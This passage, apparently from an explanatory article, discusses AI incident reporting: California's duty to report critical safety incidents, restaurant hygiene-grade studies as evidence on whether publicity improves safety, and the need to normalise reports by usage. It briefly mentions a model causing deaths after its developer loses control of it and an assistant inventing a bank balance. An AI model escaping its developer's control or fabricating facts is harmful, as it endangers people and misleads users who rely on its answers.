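The existing duties are narrower. Companies send their AI Act reports to the authorities, not the public. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymous summaries. California's law covers catastrophic dangers, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it, so it wouldn't apply to an assistant that invented someone's bank balance.

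There is mixed evidence from other industries on whether publicity improves safety. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found no such effect. They concluded that a salmonella outbreak just before the grades came in had made the later fall in admissions look like an effect of the grades.

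WhatsApp's users also can't switch to another service as easily as diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade. Reports about a bundled assistant would therefore have to influence its owner mainly through regulators, courts and journalists. The reports would also need to include how many people use the assistant and how often. Otherwise, the most popular assistant would look the most dangerous, and owners that searched hardest for faults would look worse than those that didn't search.
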